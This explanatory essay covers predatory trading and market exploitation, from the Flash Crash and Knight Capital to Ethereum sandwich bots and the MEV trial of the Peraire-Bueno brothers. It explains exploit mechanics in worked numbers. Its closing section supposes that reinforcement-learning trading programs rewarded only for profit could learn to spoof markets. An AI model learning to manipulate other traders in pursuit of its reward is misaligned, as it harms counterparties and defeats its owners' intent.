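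It is also uncertain whether the five-second halt broke the cycle and gave buyers time to return, as is usually thought. Aldrich and colleagues found that prices kept falling for about 15 seconds after trading resumed. They also noticed a change in the public price feed for SPY at around that time. From 2:42:45, the feed had included late reports of off-exchange trades. These reports weren't marked as late until 2:46:18, when the delay had reached the 90 seconds that the rules allowed. Until then, a program reading the feed would have seen the price jump back and forth between current and outdated values.

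Market makers' programs may have withdrawn because they couldn't determine which price was right, and returned when the outdated reports paused. The delays may instead have been just a result of very heavy trading. Aldrich and colleagues leave both possibilities open and add that the halt may have helped indirectly by giving firms time to catch up with their reports.

### Exploitation and ordinary reactions

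Sarao is the only person in these accounts who clearly exploited other traders. He expected them and their programs to treat large sell orders as a sign of falling prices, and he traded on their response. If he contributed to the crash, he did so by further weakening a market that was already weak.

The rest of the explanation doesn't depend on anyone exploiting anyone else. Waddell & Reed wanted to reduce its risk. The fast traders wanted to avoid holding contracts, and the arbitrageurs wanted to profit from a price difference, which usually helps keep markets aligned. Market makers in shares wanted to avoid trading at prices they did not trust. Each of these strategies made sense on a normal day, but they caused damage when they operated at the same time with few buyers in the market.

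A trader could still have exploited the volume rule through momentum ignition, by selling E-mini contracts and then trading heavily to make the program sell faster. The fast traders had much the same effect on the program, but none of the studies found that they intended this, and their unchanged behaviour suggests that they did not. The program would have responded the same way in either case, because it counted only how many contracts had traded.

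## Predatory trading against forced and faulty traders

Some traders are forced to sell quickly, unlike Waddell & Reed, which did so during the Flash Crash because of how it had set its program. When a hedge fund has borrowed money to buy shares and the shares lose value, its lender can demand more collateral (a margin call). If the fund can't provide the collateral, it has to sell. Anyone who knows this can sell the same shares and buy them back more cheaply once the fund has finished selling. *Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) sets out a theory of when this is profitable.

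### Selling first and buying back later

Margin calls are only one cause of forced trades. Some investors follow rules that require them to sell when prices fall or when a company defaults on its bonds. A short-seller, who has sold borrowed shares, may have to buy them back if the price rises. Outsiders sometimes know about these pressures. For example, a bank that lends to a hedge fund may know how close the fund is to a margin call.

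Suppose a share costs $100, and the price falls by $1 for every 100 shares sold and rises by $1 for every 100 bought. A fund that has to sell 1,000 shares receives $95 a share on average and leaves the price at $90. If a predator sells 500 shares alongside it, one for every two the fund sells, both receive $92.50 a share on average and the price falls to $85. The predator then buys back its 500 shares as the price climbs from $85 to $90, paying $87.50 on average. It gains $5 a share, or $2,500. The fund receives $2.50 less per share than it would have without the predator, so it loses the same $2,500.

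The two amounts match because nobody else gains or loses. Other investors buy an extra 500 shares as the price falls from $90 to $85, then sell them back at the same prices.

The predator doesn't profit from its own effect on the price. If the fund didn't sell, the predator's sale of 500 shares would lower the price from $100 to $95, and buying them back would raise it to $100 again, so the predator would break even. Its gain of $5 a share comes entirely from the fund's sales, which lower the price by $10. Brunnermeier and Pedersen use this difference to distinguish predatory trading from manipulation. The Oslo day traders, by contrast, created the price movement they profited from.

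The predator does even better if it can finish selling before the fund starts.

| What the predator does | Fund's average price | Lowest price | Predator's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $95.00 | $90 | $0 |
| Sells 500 shares alongside the fund | $92.50 | $85 | $2,500 |
| Sells 500 shares before the fund starts | $90.00 | $85 | $5,000 |

A fund in trouble may give predators this chance by waiting in the hope that prices will recover.

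In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's full model, large traders face limits on how many shares they can hold and how fast they can sell. They all learn at the same moment which of them has to sell. In one example with a single predator, the price falls from 116 to 100 and then settles at 110. The predator keeps selling even when the price is below 110, because the forced seller is still pushing the price down. The predator sells its last share for 101 on average and buys it back for 100.50.

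Competition between predators makes the price overshoot less, because each wants to buy back before the others do. In another example, with two predators and one forced seller, the price drops 3.33 below the level where it settles. With 18 predators and nine forced sellers, holding the same total number of shares, it drops only 0.26 below. But even with a very large number of predators, the forced sellers would do worse than if they had sold in secret, because the price falls before they have sold most of their shares.

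The falling price can also push other traders into trouble. In one case in the model, a single trader fails if everyone expects one failure, but four fail if everyone expects four. Some traders therefore sell early because they fear they will soon have to sell at a worse price, rather than to prey on others.

The best-known allegation of predatory trading concerns Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998. *Business Week* reported that Goldman Sachs and other firms that did business with the fund had sold the assets the fund needed to sell. Goldman admitted selling but said it had acted honourably and had no confidential information. Cai (2002), whom Brunnermeier and Pedersen cite, found that floor traders in Chicago exploited knowledge of the fund's positions in Treasury bond futures.

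### Is it better to announce a large trade?

The theory suggests that a trader who has to sell should keep quiet about it. Admati and Pfleiderer (1991) argued instead that an investor with no private information about an asset's value can get a better price by announcing the trade in advance, which they called "sunshine trading". The announcement attracts people who want to take the other side, as well as traders willing to hold the asset for a while.

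In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, the other large traders compete to buy from the forced seller straight away if they have enough spare capacity. With one forced seller and two other traders, this happens if all three were using less than half of their capacity. But spare capacity costs traders profits in normal times, so Brunnermeier and Pedersen expect them to keep too little to prevent predation altogether.

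In *Liquidity, Resiliency and Market Quality Around Predictable Trades*, Bessembinder, Carrion and colleagues (2015) argue that the answer depends largely on how long price impact lasts. In their model, an investor sells a known quantity in one period, and others can trade before, during and after the sale. The table applies the model to a sale of 20 units of an asset priced at $100, where each unit sold lowers the price by five cents.

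| Who else knows about the sale | Seller's price if the impact is gone by the next period | Seller's price if the impact never fades |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $99.00 | $99.00 |
| One trader | $99.33 | $98.67 |
| Many competing traders | $99.67 | $99.00 |

If price impact fades quickly, a trader who sells early does little harm, because the price has recovered by the time the investor sells. The trader then buys part of what the investor is selling, which spreads the selling pressure over three periods instead of one. If the impact never fades, a single trader who knows about the sale harms the investor, much as in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model.

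Bessembinder and colleagues tested these ideas on the United States Oil Fund, which tries to track the price of oil by holding futures. Each month the fund has to "roll" its holdings by selling contracts that are about to expire and buying the next ones. It publishes the dates, and anyone can estimate the amounts from public figures on its assets. In 2009 the *Wall Street Journal* quoted a trader who said profiting from these rolls was "like taking candy from a baby".

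The researchers had account-level records of trading in oil futures from March 2008 to February 2009. Over that year, the fund's monthly sale grew from 4,445 contracts, or 1% of the day's trading in the expiring contract, to 85,055 contracts, or 16%. Despite these large orders, trading conditions were slightly better on roll days than on other days.

| Measure | Other days | Roll days |
|---|---|---|
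| Spread, expiring contract (basis points) | 1.17 | 1.13 |
| Spread, next contract (basis points) | 1.51 | 1.40 |
| Buy orders near the best price, expiring contract | 48 | 53 |
| Sell orders near the best price, next contract | 19 | 21 |
| Accounts supplying liquidity, expiring contract | 9,698 | 10,470 |
| Accounts supplying liquidity, next contract | 860 | 1,416 |

Temporary price impact also faded quickly in the expiring contract, where only about 1% remained after a minute. In the next contract, about a third still remained after three minutes.

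Bessembinder and colleagues looked at accounts that ended the week around each roll with roughly the holdings they had started with. More of these accounts than usual traded in the same direction as the fund before the roll day, then took the other side of its trades on the day itself. The researchers found no increase in the behavior of Brunnermeier and Pedersen's predators, who would trade in the same direction as the fund on the roll day. The published version, *Liquidity, resiliency and market quality around predictable trades* (Bessembinder, Carrion and colleagues, 2016), also reports no evidence of systematic predation.

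The test could have missed predation within a single day. A trader who sold an hour before the fund and bought everything back that afternoon would have had no net change in holdings for the day. But this would have been risky, because the fund usually arranged to trade at the day's closing price through other firms, and outsiders did not know when those firms would trade.

Bessembinder and colleagues estimate that rolling still cost the fund about 25 basis points a month, or 3% a year, between 2006 and 2013. The price gap between the two contracts typically began to widen well before the roll, which is consistent with some people trading ahead. But the data can't show what the fund would have paid if nobody had traded ahead, and in the researchers' model it would usually have paid more.

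Later evidence is mixed. Bianchi, Büchner and Kozhan (2018), in *Predictability of Order Imbalance, Market Quality and Equity Cost of Capital*, found that markets were more liquid when the balance between purchases and sales was easier to predict. This fits the idea of sunshine trading, though it doesn't prove that predictability improved liquidity. During the 2020 oil crash, InvestmentNews' *Oil ETF roils already volatile crude markets* described the same oil fund as a rich target for speculators trading ahead of it. This is a press report without account records, but price impact plausibly lasted longer in such a turbulent market.

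### The quantitative funds in August 2007

A price that plunges and then recovers is weak evidence of predation, because forced selling alone can produce the same pattern. Better evidence would show that particular traders knew who had to sell, sold the same assets, and planned to buy them back.

In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds that used quantitative models to choose shares suffered record losses. These funds bought some shares and sold others short so that market-wide movements would largely cancel out. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) cites reports that some of the most consistently profitable of these funds lost between 5% and 30% that month. Most of the losses came on 7, 8 and 9 August. Prices rebounded strongly on 10 August, but many funds had already cut their positions and missed part of the recovery.

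Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund or bank trading desk quickly sold off its portfolio, possibly to meet a margin call on unrelated investments in mortgages or other credit. Its trades moved prices against other funds with similar portfolios. Those funds then cut their own positions to limit their losses, which moved prices further. The funds had crowded into similar positions because they used similar methods, and heavy borrowing multiplied their losses.

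Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' holdings, so they simulated portfolios built with well-known methods. In a follow-up study with the same main title, they used these simulations to identify two bursts of apparent forced selling, one on the morning of 1 August and the other from the market's opening until about 1 p.m. on 6 August. A portfolio of shares chosen for their past price gains, with eight-to-one leverage, would have lost about 31% over 8 and 9 August.

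They also simulated a simple market-making strategy of buying shares that had just fallen and selling shares that had just risen. It usually made money but lost money that week, and the researchers suspect that real market makers traded less as a result. Positions opened on 8 August and held for five days would have earned 8.2% before costs. Real traders probably couldn't have earned that much, but the size of the return suggests that few were willing or able to wait for prices to recover.

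All of this fits crowding and a shortage of buyers, and Khandani and Lo's explanation doesn't require predation, though they call their evidence indirect and their conclusions speculative. In 2007 they wrote that some professionals knew what had happened, but in the follow-up they thought that even people directly involved may not have understood the wider situation. This makes widespread predation less likely, because predators need to know who is selling. A bank that financed the first seller could still have known enough to exploit it, but the simulations could not detect that.

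### Knight Capital's faulty program

A faulty program can be as vulnerable as a fund facing a margin call, because it may keep trading at almost any price. On the morning of 1 August 2012, a program at Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, bought and sold shares uncontrollably for about 45 minutes. The SEC described the failure in an October 2013 order against the firm.

Knight had installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges. The eighth still contained an old function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so customer orders that reached the eighth server activated it. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that signaled to Power Peg that an order was complete, so the function kept sending new orders after the original ones had been filled.

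The program turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want in 80 stocks, and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in the other 74. It lost more than $460 million, or about 7% of the combined value of these positions.

In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Other traders clearly profited, but they could have done so without knowing that anything was wrong. A market maker's program that raised its price after every sale would have sold to Knight at higher and higher prices by following its usual rule. A trader who recognised the fault could have bought shares first and sold them to Knight a minute later. The SEC's order covers Knight's own failures and does not report whether anyone did this.

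After Knight stopped the program, it became an ordinary forced trader. It had billions of dollars of positions to close, and many people knew it was in trouble. According to press reports, it sold the positions to Goldman Sachs in a single deal. Goldman could ask for a discount because it knew Knight was desperate, but the private sale spared Knight from closing its positions in 154 stocks while others watched.

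### The crypto liquidations of 10 October 2025

Cryptocurrency exchanges usually automate forced selling. Many customers trade perpetual futures (contracts with no expiry date) and put up only a small part of a position's value as collateral. If the price moves too far against them, the exchange's software closes the position. The rules are public, so a trader can estimate the prices at which many positions will close and try to push the market to those prices.

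On 10 October 2025, President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and cryptocurrency prices plunged. Within 24 hours, exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of positions, a record at the time, affecting over 1.6 million traders, according to the data firm CoinGlass. Each forced sale lowered prices and brought other positions closer to their limits. This could have happened without any predators, because the tariff news gave people a reason to sell and the exchanges' software closed more positions as prices fell.

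Some exchanges also closed profitable positions because they could not find enough buyers for the losing ones. In these markets, an exchange may therefore close a predator's winning trade before the predator chooses to, a risk that Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model leaves out.

Two claims of deliberate exploitation attracted particular attention. One concerned a trader on Hyperliquid who bet heavily on falling prices shortly before the tariff announcement and reportedly made well over $100 million. The timing could reflect inside knowledge or just luck, but neither would show that the trader set out to exploit forced sellers.

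The other claim, that an attacker exploited a weakness at Binance, is closer to predatory trading. Binance, the largest exchange, let customers use a token called USDe as collateral and valued it at the price on its own market. USDe is supposed to be worth about a dollar, but it fell to around 65 cents on Binance while staying much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Anyone who pushed down the price on Binance could have forced the closure of other customers' positions. Binance had already announced that it would change how it valued such tokens, so some traders suspected that an attacker had acted before the change took effect.

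Binance later paid affected customers about $283 million but denied that USDe's fall had caused the crash. Binance says the wider market hit bottom at about 21:20 UTC and the severe fall in USDe began only after 21:36. If so, an attack on USDe could not have caused the main crash, though it could have wiped out customers who had used the token as collateral. But the timeline comes from Binance, and it doesn't show who sold USDe or why.

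## Sandwich bots on Ethereum and the trap set for them

A decentralized exchange is a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, whereas Binance keeps its customers' orders on its own computers. The public can usually see a trade on a decentralized exchange before it takes effect. On the Ethereum blockchain, some bots make money through sandwich attacks, in which they buy just before someone else's pending purchase and sell just after it. Other people have made millions of dollars by setting traps for these bots.

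### Who decides which trade goes first

Ethereum records transactions in groups called blocks, about one every 12 seconds. A new transaction normally waits in a public pool, the mempool, and carries a fee for whoever includes it in a block. No company runs the network, so everyone who might produce the next block needs to see the waiting transactions. *The Great MEV Heist* (2024) explains that the public can therefore see them too. Block producers prefer the transactions with the highest fees, so a bot that detects a large purchase in the pool can offer a higher fee and buy first.

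*Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) gave the first systematic account of these bots. In one example from November 2018, someone apparently made a typing error and offered to buy an obscure token at ten times the market price. A bot bought the token elsewhere on the same exchange and sold it to that buyer in a single transaction. If either trade had failed, the smart contract would have undone the other, so the bot could not have been left with unwanted tokens. Daian and colleagues counted at least $6 million in revenue from similarly risk-free trades.

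Bots often found the same opportunity and bid against each other. In one contest, a bot offered a fee of 25.10 per unit of computation, and a second bot offered 25.00 about 1.6 seconds later. The second bot raised its offer to 28.75 almost at once, and the first raised its own to 28.81 within a tenth of a second. The fees went to the miners, who produced Ethereum's blocks at the time. Miners could also have taken the opportunities themselves, since they chose the order of transactions.

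Daian and colleagues called the profits available to miners "miner extractable value" (MEV) and warned that large enough profits could tempt miners to rewrite old blocks. MEV now usually stands for "maximal extractable value", the most that anyone can earn by adding, leaving out or reordering transactions in a block.

In September 2022, Ethereum replaced miners with validators. Each validator deposits 32 ether, Ethereum's currency, and the network picks one at random to propose each block. Most validators use MEV-Boost, an optional program that lets them leave the arranging of transactions to specialists. *Defendants' Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motions to Dismiss* (2024), a court filing discussed below, summarises how this works:

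- A searcher, who typically runs a bot, sends a builder a bundle of transactions in a chosen order.
- The builder combines bundles from many searchers into a block and sends it to a relay.
- The relay shows the validator a summary of the block, called a header, and the payment on offer.
- The validator signs the header, and only then does the relay release the full contents.

The last step protects searchers. A validator who could read a profitable bundle before committing to it could copy the trades or rearrange them.

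### A sandwich in numbers

Many decentralized exchanges have no order book. Traders trade against a pool of two currencies, and a formula sets the price. In the most common design, each trade leaves the product of the two amounts in the pool unchanged, apart from fees.

Suppose a pool holds 100 ether and 200,000 dollars, so the product is 20 million. A trader adds 10,000 dollars. The pool now has 210,000 dollars and must keep 20,000,000 / 210,000 = 95.24 ether, so the trader receives 4.76 ether.

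A bot sees this purchase in the mempool and spends 10,000 dollars first.

| Trade | Dollars in the pool afterwards | Ether in the pool afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot buys | 210,000 | 95.24 | Bot receives 4.76 ether |
| Victim buys | 220,000 | 90.91 | Victim receives 4.33 ether |
| Bot sells | 209,050 | 95.67 | Bot receives 10,950 dollars |

The bot makes about 950 dollars before fees, and the victim gets 0.43 ether less. At the pool's price after the trades, that ether is worth about 950 dollars, so the bot's gain comes entirely from the victim. If the pool charged 0.3% on each trade, the bot would still make about 886 dollars, minus whatever it paid to secure its place in the block.

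Traders can protect themselves by setting a minimum amount they will accept, below which the trade fails. In the table above, the victim must have been willing to accept about 9% less than the 4.76 ether. A stricter limit greatly reduces how much the bot can take from the trade.

| Shortfall the victim will accept | Most the bot can spend first | Bot's gain before fees |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1,032 | $105 |
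| 5% | $5,322 | $524 |
| 9.1% | $10,000 | $950 |

A sandwich attack is a form of order anticipation, but the bot can read the size of the purchase and the buyer's limit in the pending transaction instead of guessing how much the buyer wants. It can also arrange to trade immediately before and after that transaction. The main risk to the bot is that someone changes the sequence of these trades.

*Sandwich-Bot Slayer* (Oramas, 2026) cites an estimate that sandwich attacks cost Ethereum traders around $60 million a year. One bot, jaredfromsubway.eth, has been tied to about 70% of the attacks.

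### Tokens made to trap bots

Sandwich bots have to act within seconds, so they rely on fixed rules to recognise profitable targets. In 2021, a trader exploited this with a token called Salmonella. It looked like any other token, but its code gave anyone except its owner only 10% of what they were owed, while reporting that the full amount had arrived.

The trader set up a pool containing Salmonella and posted purchases that looked worth sandwiching. Bots spent ether on the token, received a tenth of the tokens they had paid for, and then could not complete their sales. The trader reportedly made about $250,000 and publicly explained the method. According to the defendants' memorandum, one of the victims then built a similar trap and caught many more bots.

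In June 2026, someone set a more elaborate trap for jaredfromsubway.eth. Protos' *MEV bot JaredFromSubway.eth loses $7.5M to approvals honeypot* reports that the trap gave the bot a run of small wins over almost a hundred blocks. The trap used 66 fake token contracts and led the bot to grant approvals, which let another program move its tokens. The attacker then used those approvals to take about $7.5 million in a single transaction. The Block's *Notorious 'jaredfromsubway' MEV bot drained for roughly $7.5 million in counter-MEV honeypot* (2026) reports that the attacker converted the proceeds into about 4,427 ether.

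In both traps, the bot relied on a token's apparent behaviour to predict what the token would do next. The small wins in 2026 probably made the trap more effective, because a small test trade would have revealed nothing wrong. If jaredfromsubway.eth's share of the losses matches its share of the attacks, it costs other traders about $42 million a year, so the trap took roughly as much from the bot as other traders lose to it in two months.

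### The April 2023 operation

Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made much more by reordering the transactions in a block. They acquired 16 validators, for which they put up 529.5 ether, then worth about $880,000, according to ForkLog. Prosecutors said they planned the operation for months and studied how their targets traded. Their plan had four stages, starting with "The Bait" and "Unblinding the block", according to cryptonewz's *How MIT Brothers Allegedly Cheated a Noxious-But-Accepted Ethereum Practice for $25M* (2024).

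On 2 April 2023, when one of their validators was due to propose a block, the brothers submitted eight lure transactions, each an offer to buy tokens. Sandwich bots responded with eight bundles, each containing a purchase before the lure and a sale after it. Together the bots committed about $25 million of stablecoins, tokens meant to hold a value of one dollar.

The brothers' validator then signed a header with two important fields set to zero. The relay, Ultrasound, did not check those fields and released the block's contents anyway (Chowdhary, 2026, *Why the Falsified Fields Didn't Matter*). The brothers could now read the bots' trades and build a different block. They kept the bots' purchases but replaced the lures with sales of the same tokens, which they already owned.

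An invented example shows why the bots lost nearly everything. A small pool holds 100 tokens and 200 dollars, and the lure is an order to spend 1,000 dollars on tokens, with no minimum on the number received.

| Step | Order the bot planned | Order in the trap |
|---|---|---|
| Bot spends $2,000 | Receives 90.9 tokens | Receives 90.9 tokens |
| Next trade | Lure spends $1,000 | Trapper sells 100 tokens for $2,017 |
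| Bot sells its tokens | Receives $2,994 | Receives $83 |
| Bot's result before fees | Gain of $994 | Loss of $1,917 |

Spending $2,000 in a pool with only $200 captures nearly all of the lure's money if the transactions execute in the order the bot planned, though it looks reckless. The trapper's 100 tokens were worth only $200 at the original price, but the bot's purchase raised the price enormously, and the trapper then sold at the higher price.

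At trial, prosecutors showed that one bot had exchanged $2.3 million for Shiba Inu tokens worth $8.25. In the indictment, they had said that the bots could not make their final sales and that the tokens they had bought were "effectively worthless". The brothers' lawyers replied that these tokens traded widely on several exchanges. Both sides could be right, because a widely traded token can still have a tiny pool on one exchange.

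According to the indictment, the bots' bundles contained conditions meant to stop the first purchase unless the lure and the sale followed it. The defence pointed out that the indictment did not explain why those conditions failed. The conditions may have failed because builders enforced them, so they no longer applied once a validator had the individual transactions and could build its own block.

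The operation combined all three kinds of exploitation. The brothers predicted how the bots would respond, provoked that response, and misled the bots about which trade would come next. The lures resembled Coscia's large orders in that the brothers did not intend them to trade in that block. But the brothers' lawyers said all eight lures later went through in other blocks.

### The case for fraud

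Prosecutors charged the brothers in May 2024 with wire fraud and with conspiracies to commit wire fraud and money laundering. Under US law, wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, roughly a falsehood that could influence the recipient's decision. CoinDesk's *Brothers Accused of $25M Ethereum Exploit as U.S. Reveals Fraud Charges* (2024) called the case the first US criminal action related to MEV.

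The prosecution's best argument concerned the relay, which the indictment compared to an escrow account. The relay holds a block's contents until a validator commits to that block. The brothers signed a header that could not lead to publication, so they obtained the contents without making the commitment. On this view, the signature was a false promise even though the relay failed to check it.

Prosecutors also argued that the brothers had presented themselves as an "honest validator". According to Blockworks' *Crypto trials need clearer explanations of DeFi and its rules*, prosecutors compared the operation to bringing a device into a casino to game the system.

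Evidence of concealment supported the claim of bad intent. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency* says the brothers set up shell companies, refused to return the money, and searched online for extradition procedures and the crimes they were later charged with. That suggests they feared prosecution, but people may fear prosecution for conduct that turns out to be legal.

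### The case against it

The defence said that the brothers had never told the bots' owners anything false. Searchers and validators do not communicate with each other, and anyone could read the relay's code. The lawyers argued that if that code released a block in return for an incomplete header, the release could not be the result of a trick.

The brothers' lawyers also said that nobody had warned their clients that such conduct could be a crime. MEV-Boost was only seven months old, and the government had not prosecuted the people behind sandwich attacks or traps such as Salmonella. The lawyers accepted that a regulation could forbid conduct that the software permits, but said that no such regulation applied here.

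The brothers also argued, less convincingly, that the signature could not have caused the losses because the bots had already traded away their money. But the bots' purchases were still in an unpublished block when the relay released it, and they took effect only when the brothers published their own version of the block.

Coin Center (2025), a group that campaigns for the right to use open cryptocurrency networks, told the court that "honest" validation means only obeying Ethereum's mathematical rules. Under those rules, a validator that proposes two conflicting blocks loses part of its deposit, a penalty called slashing. The network had automatically slashed the brothers' validator, and Coin Center argued that this was the only penalty participants expected.

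That penalty could hardly have deterred anyone from this operation. At the roughly $1,660 per ether that the brothers paid, a validator's entire deposit was worth about $53,000, compared with gains of $25 million. MEV-Boost is also an addition to Ethereum's rules, so the brothers could have obeyed those rules and still broken a promise to the relay. The developers later patched the flaw, which suggests they had not meant relays to work this way.

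The government compared the case to spoofing. DeFi Education Fund (2025), another advocacy group, answered that traders on regulated exchanges agree to rules against spoofing, so placing an order there implies that they are following those rules. Ethereum has no terms of use from which to infer such a promise. This reply is strong for the lures but less convincing for the signature, because prosecutors could point to a specific commitment given in return for information.

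### From a hung jury to an acquittal

In July 2025, the court refused to dismiss the charges because it needed more facts to decide whether the brothers had received fair notice. Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grads Charged in $25 Million Ethereum Heist Must Face Trial* (2025) notes that they could still raise the issue again.

The jury could not agree after three days of deliberation, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial in November 2025. In their eleventh note, quoted in DL News' *Jury left sleepless, crying and confused as mistrial declared*, the jurors said some of them had cried and many had not slept. The two sides mostly agreed about what had happened, but the jurors had to decide whether it was fraud. One of them said afterwards that the case was too complicated.

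On 16 November 2026, Clarke acquitted the brothers of all charges. She found that no reasonable reading of the trial evidence could show a material misrepresentation. The zeros in the header "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient", because the relay never checked them.

The zeros do seem to have mattered in another way. Prosecutors alleged that the brothers knew the signature could not be verified for publication, which may have helped them publish their own block instead. But the relay would also have released the contents for a correct signature, so the false fields did not make it do anything it would not otherwise have done. Clarke's reasoning might not apply to someone who forged data to pass a check that a relay actually made.

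Clarke also found no misrepresentation in the brothers' transactions, which "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct" (The Jerusalem Post, *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*). She accepted that the operation may have gone against the spirit of MEV-Boost, but found that this was not enough for fraud. Toon's *Code is Law* (2026) reports that she compared the operation with Avraham Eisenberg's 2022 exploit of the cryptocurrency exchange Mango Markets. Another judge had overturned the charges against Eisenberg in 2025 on similar grounds.

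The ruling is narrower than the slogan "code is law". Clarke said she was not deciding whether the brothers had acted morally or had committed some other crime. She concluded that prosecutors had not proved an essential part of the offence, whereas the Norwegian judges acquitted two day traders despite finding that they had manipulated the market. The court closed the case, so there will be no second trial.

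### Hiding trades or making their order irrelevant

Traders can avoid the public mempool by sending transactions directly to a builder, a practice known as private order flow. Bots that watch only the mempool can't sandwich these transactions, but the trader has to trust the builder and everyone else who handles them. The April 2023 operation shows the risk, because the bots' bundles were private until the relay released them. Attackers also use private channels, and *A Flash(bot) in the Pan* (2022) set out to measure the value extracted through them.

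Batch settlement gives everyone who trades the same pair of currencies in a batch the same price, so going first gives no advantage. In the earlier example, the bot and the victim would each spend 10,000 dollars and receive 4.55 ether, at 2,200 dollars per ether. The bot would have to wait for a later batch to sell. If other traders had brought the price back to 2,000 dollars by then, the bot would lose about 909 dollars. The victim would still get less ether than if the bot had stayed away, but the bot would no longer have a reason to join in. Some economists have proposed similar auctions for stock exchanges.

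A third approach is to encrypt transactions until the network has fixed their order. In a related method, commitment, traders submit a sealed version of a trade and reveal it later. *Commitment Against Front Running Attacks* (2023) examines this as a defence. Both methods can add delay, and encryption also needs some way to stop anyone from decrypting the trades early. Otherwise, the people holding the keys could read the trades and carry out sandwich attacks themselves.

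These defences can protect individual trades, but their effect on total losses is much less certain. Traders still lose an estimated $60 million a year, which suggests that many leave themselves exposed, but the estimate doesn't show how much they would have lost without the defences. Losses could also rise or fall from year to year because the amount of trading changes. The effect of setting a strict minimum is more predictable. In the example, it cuts the bot's gain from $950 to $105, but it also makes more trades fail when prices move for ordinary reasons.

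## Trading programs that learn to manipulate

In the cases so far, people chose the method of exploitation. Michael Coscia told his programmer what he wanted, and the brothers who trapped Ethereum's sandwich bots planned their operation for months. A learning trader is a program that develops its trading strategy by training on outcomes instead of following rules a person wrote. If its owner trains it only to make money, it might learn to manipulate without anyone intending it to.

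Most experiments on this question use reinforcement learning. The program observes the market, takes an action such as placing an order, and receives a number called a reward, which is usually its profit. It starts by acting mostly at random and gradually shifts towards actions that have led to higher rewards. The researchers choose what it can observe, which actions it can take and how to calculate the reward, but they don't tell it when to take each action.

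In Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, the program estimates the value of each action in each situation:

value of an action = immediate reward + γ × value of the situation that follows,

where γ is a number slightly below one that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a false order costs $1 in fees and raises the profit on the next sale from $10 to $15. If γ is 0.9, placing the false order is worth −1 + 0.9 × 15 = $12.50, while waiting and then selling is worth 0.9 × 10 = $9. A program that has tried both often enough will place the false order, although it has no concept of deception.

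### What traders gain and risk by reading the order book

Spoofing works only if other traders use the order book to make decisions. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) simulates a market to compare what traders gain from reading the book with what they lose to a spoofer. The market has 28 or 65 ordinary traders and one security, whose value changes over time. Each trader arrives about 50 times, receives a noisy estimate of the value, and offers to buy or sell one unit. Traders differ in how much they want to own the security, so both sides can gain from a trade.

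The traders choose among eleven strategies. Seven set a price from the trader's own estimate, without using the order book. The other four are for book readers, who use recent orders and trades to estimate the chance that an order at each price will trade, then pick the price with the highest expected gain.

Suppose a book reader values a unit at $100 and estimates a 40% chance of buying at $96 and a 70% chance at $98. Its expected gain is $1.60 at $96 and $1.40 at $98, so it bids $96. A spoofer then posts a large order to buy at $97, which nobody fills. The book reader treats the unfilled order as evidence that low bids rarely succeed and cuts its estimate for $96 to, say, 20%. The expected gain at $96 drops to $0.80, so it bids $98 instead.

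The researchers wrote the spoofer's strategy themselves. The spoofer keeps a buy order for 200 units one price step below the best bid, in a market where each side of the order book normally holds 12 to 30 units. The simulation lets the spoofer move this order instantly whenever someone might fill it, so the spoofer doesn't run the risk Coscia did of having the order filled.

For each market, Wang and colleagues looked for equilibria, mixes of strategies where no trader would gain by switching to another strategy on the list. The table shows five of their 65-trader markets. Gains from trade are the ordinary traders' combined gains, which could not exceed about 43,526 on average. Where the table gives a range, the researchers found more than one equilibrium.

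| Changes in value / noise in traders' estimates | Book readers, no spoofer | Book readers, with spoofer | Gains if nobody can read the book | Gains with book reading, no spoofer | Gains with book reading and spoofer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small / low | 71–95% | 70% | 40,779–42,938 | 43,010–43,157 | 42,868–42,993 |
| Medium / medium | 56% | 52% | 39,622 | 42,745–42,807 | 42,624 |
| Large / medium | 32–37% | 0% | 40,458 | 42,144–42,383 | 40,091 |
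| Small / high | 94% | 74–80% | 43,173–43,327 | 42,946 | 43,061–43,103 |
| Large / high | 89% | 71% | 43,197 | 42,981 | 43,143 |

In the medium market, reading the order book raises the gains from trade by about 8%, and spoofing lowers them by less than half a percent. About half of the traders keep reading the book despite the spoofer, because they gain more from the information than they lose to the deception. Book reading also generally makes prices more accurate.

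Spoofing does much more damage in the market with large changes in value and medium noise. There the spoofer causes every trader to stop reading the order book, and gains fall by about 5%, to roughly the level of a market where nobody can read it. The spoofer then deceives no one, so the whole loss comes from traders giving up useful information. The researchers could not check every mix of strategies, so other outcomes may exist.

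The exceptions are the two markets with very noisy estimates, where traders do slightly better when nobody can read the order book, and the spoofer doesn't clearly reduce their gains. Wang and colleagues suggest that noise and spoofing together lead some traders to other strategies that happen to work well.

The researchers also added the spoofer without letting any trader change strategy. In the markets with 65 traders, the book readers then lost 238 in total on average, while the other traders gained 40. A spoofer that bought and resold a single unit earned only about 4 more than it would have by making the same trades without spoofing. That was far less than its victims lost, though it could presumably earn more by trading more units.

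Trading programs that read the order book can protect themselves from spoofing by ignoring a little of the information in it. Wang and colleagues tested a version that ignores orders at the second-best price, where the spoofer places its own. In one market, spoofing lowered total gains from about 42,100 to 41,700 when everyone used the ordinary version, but gains stayed at about 42,100 with the cautious version. Both outcomes were equilibria, so traders might keep using the vulnerable version even when a better one is available.

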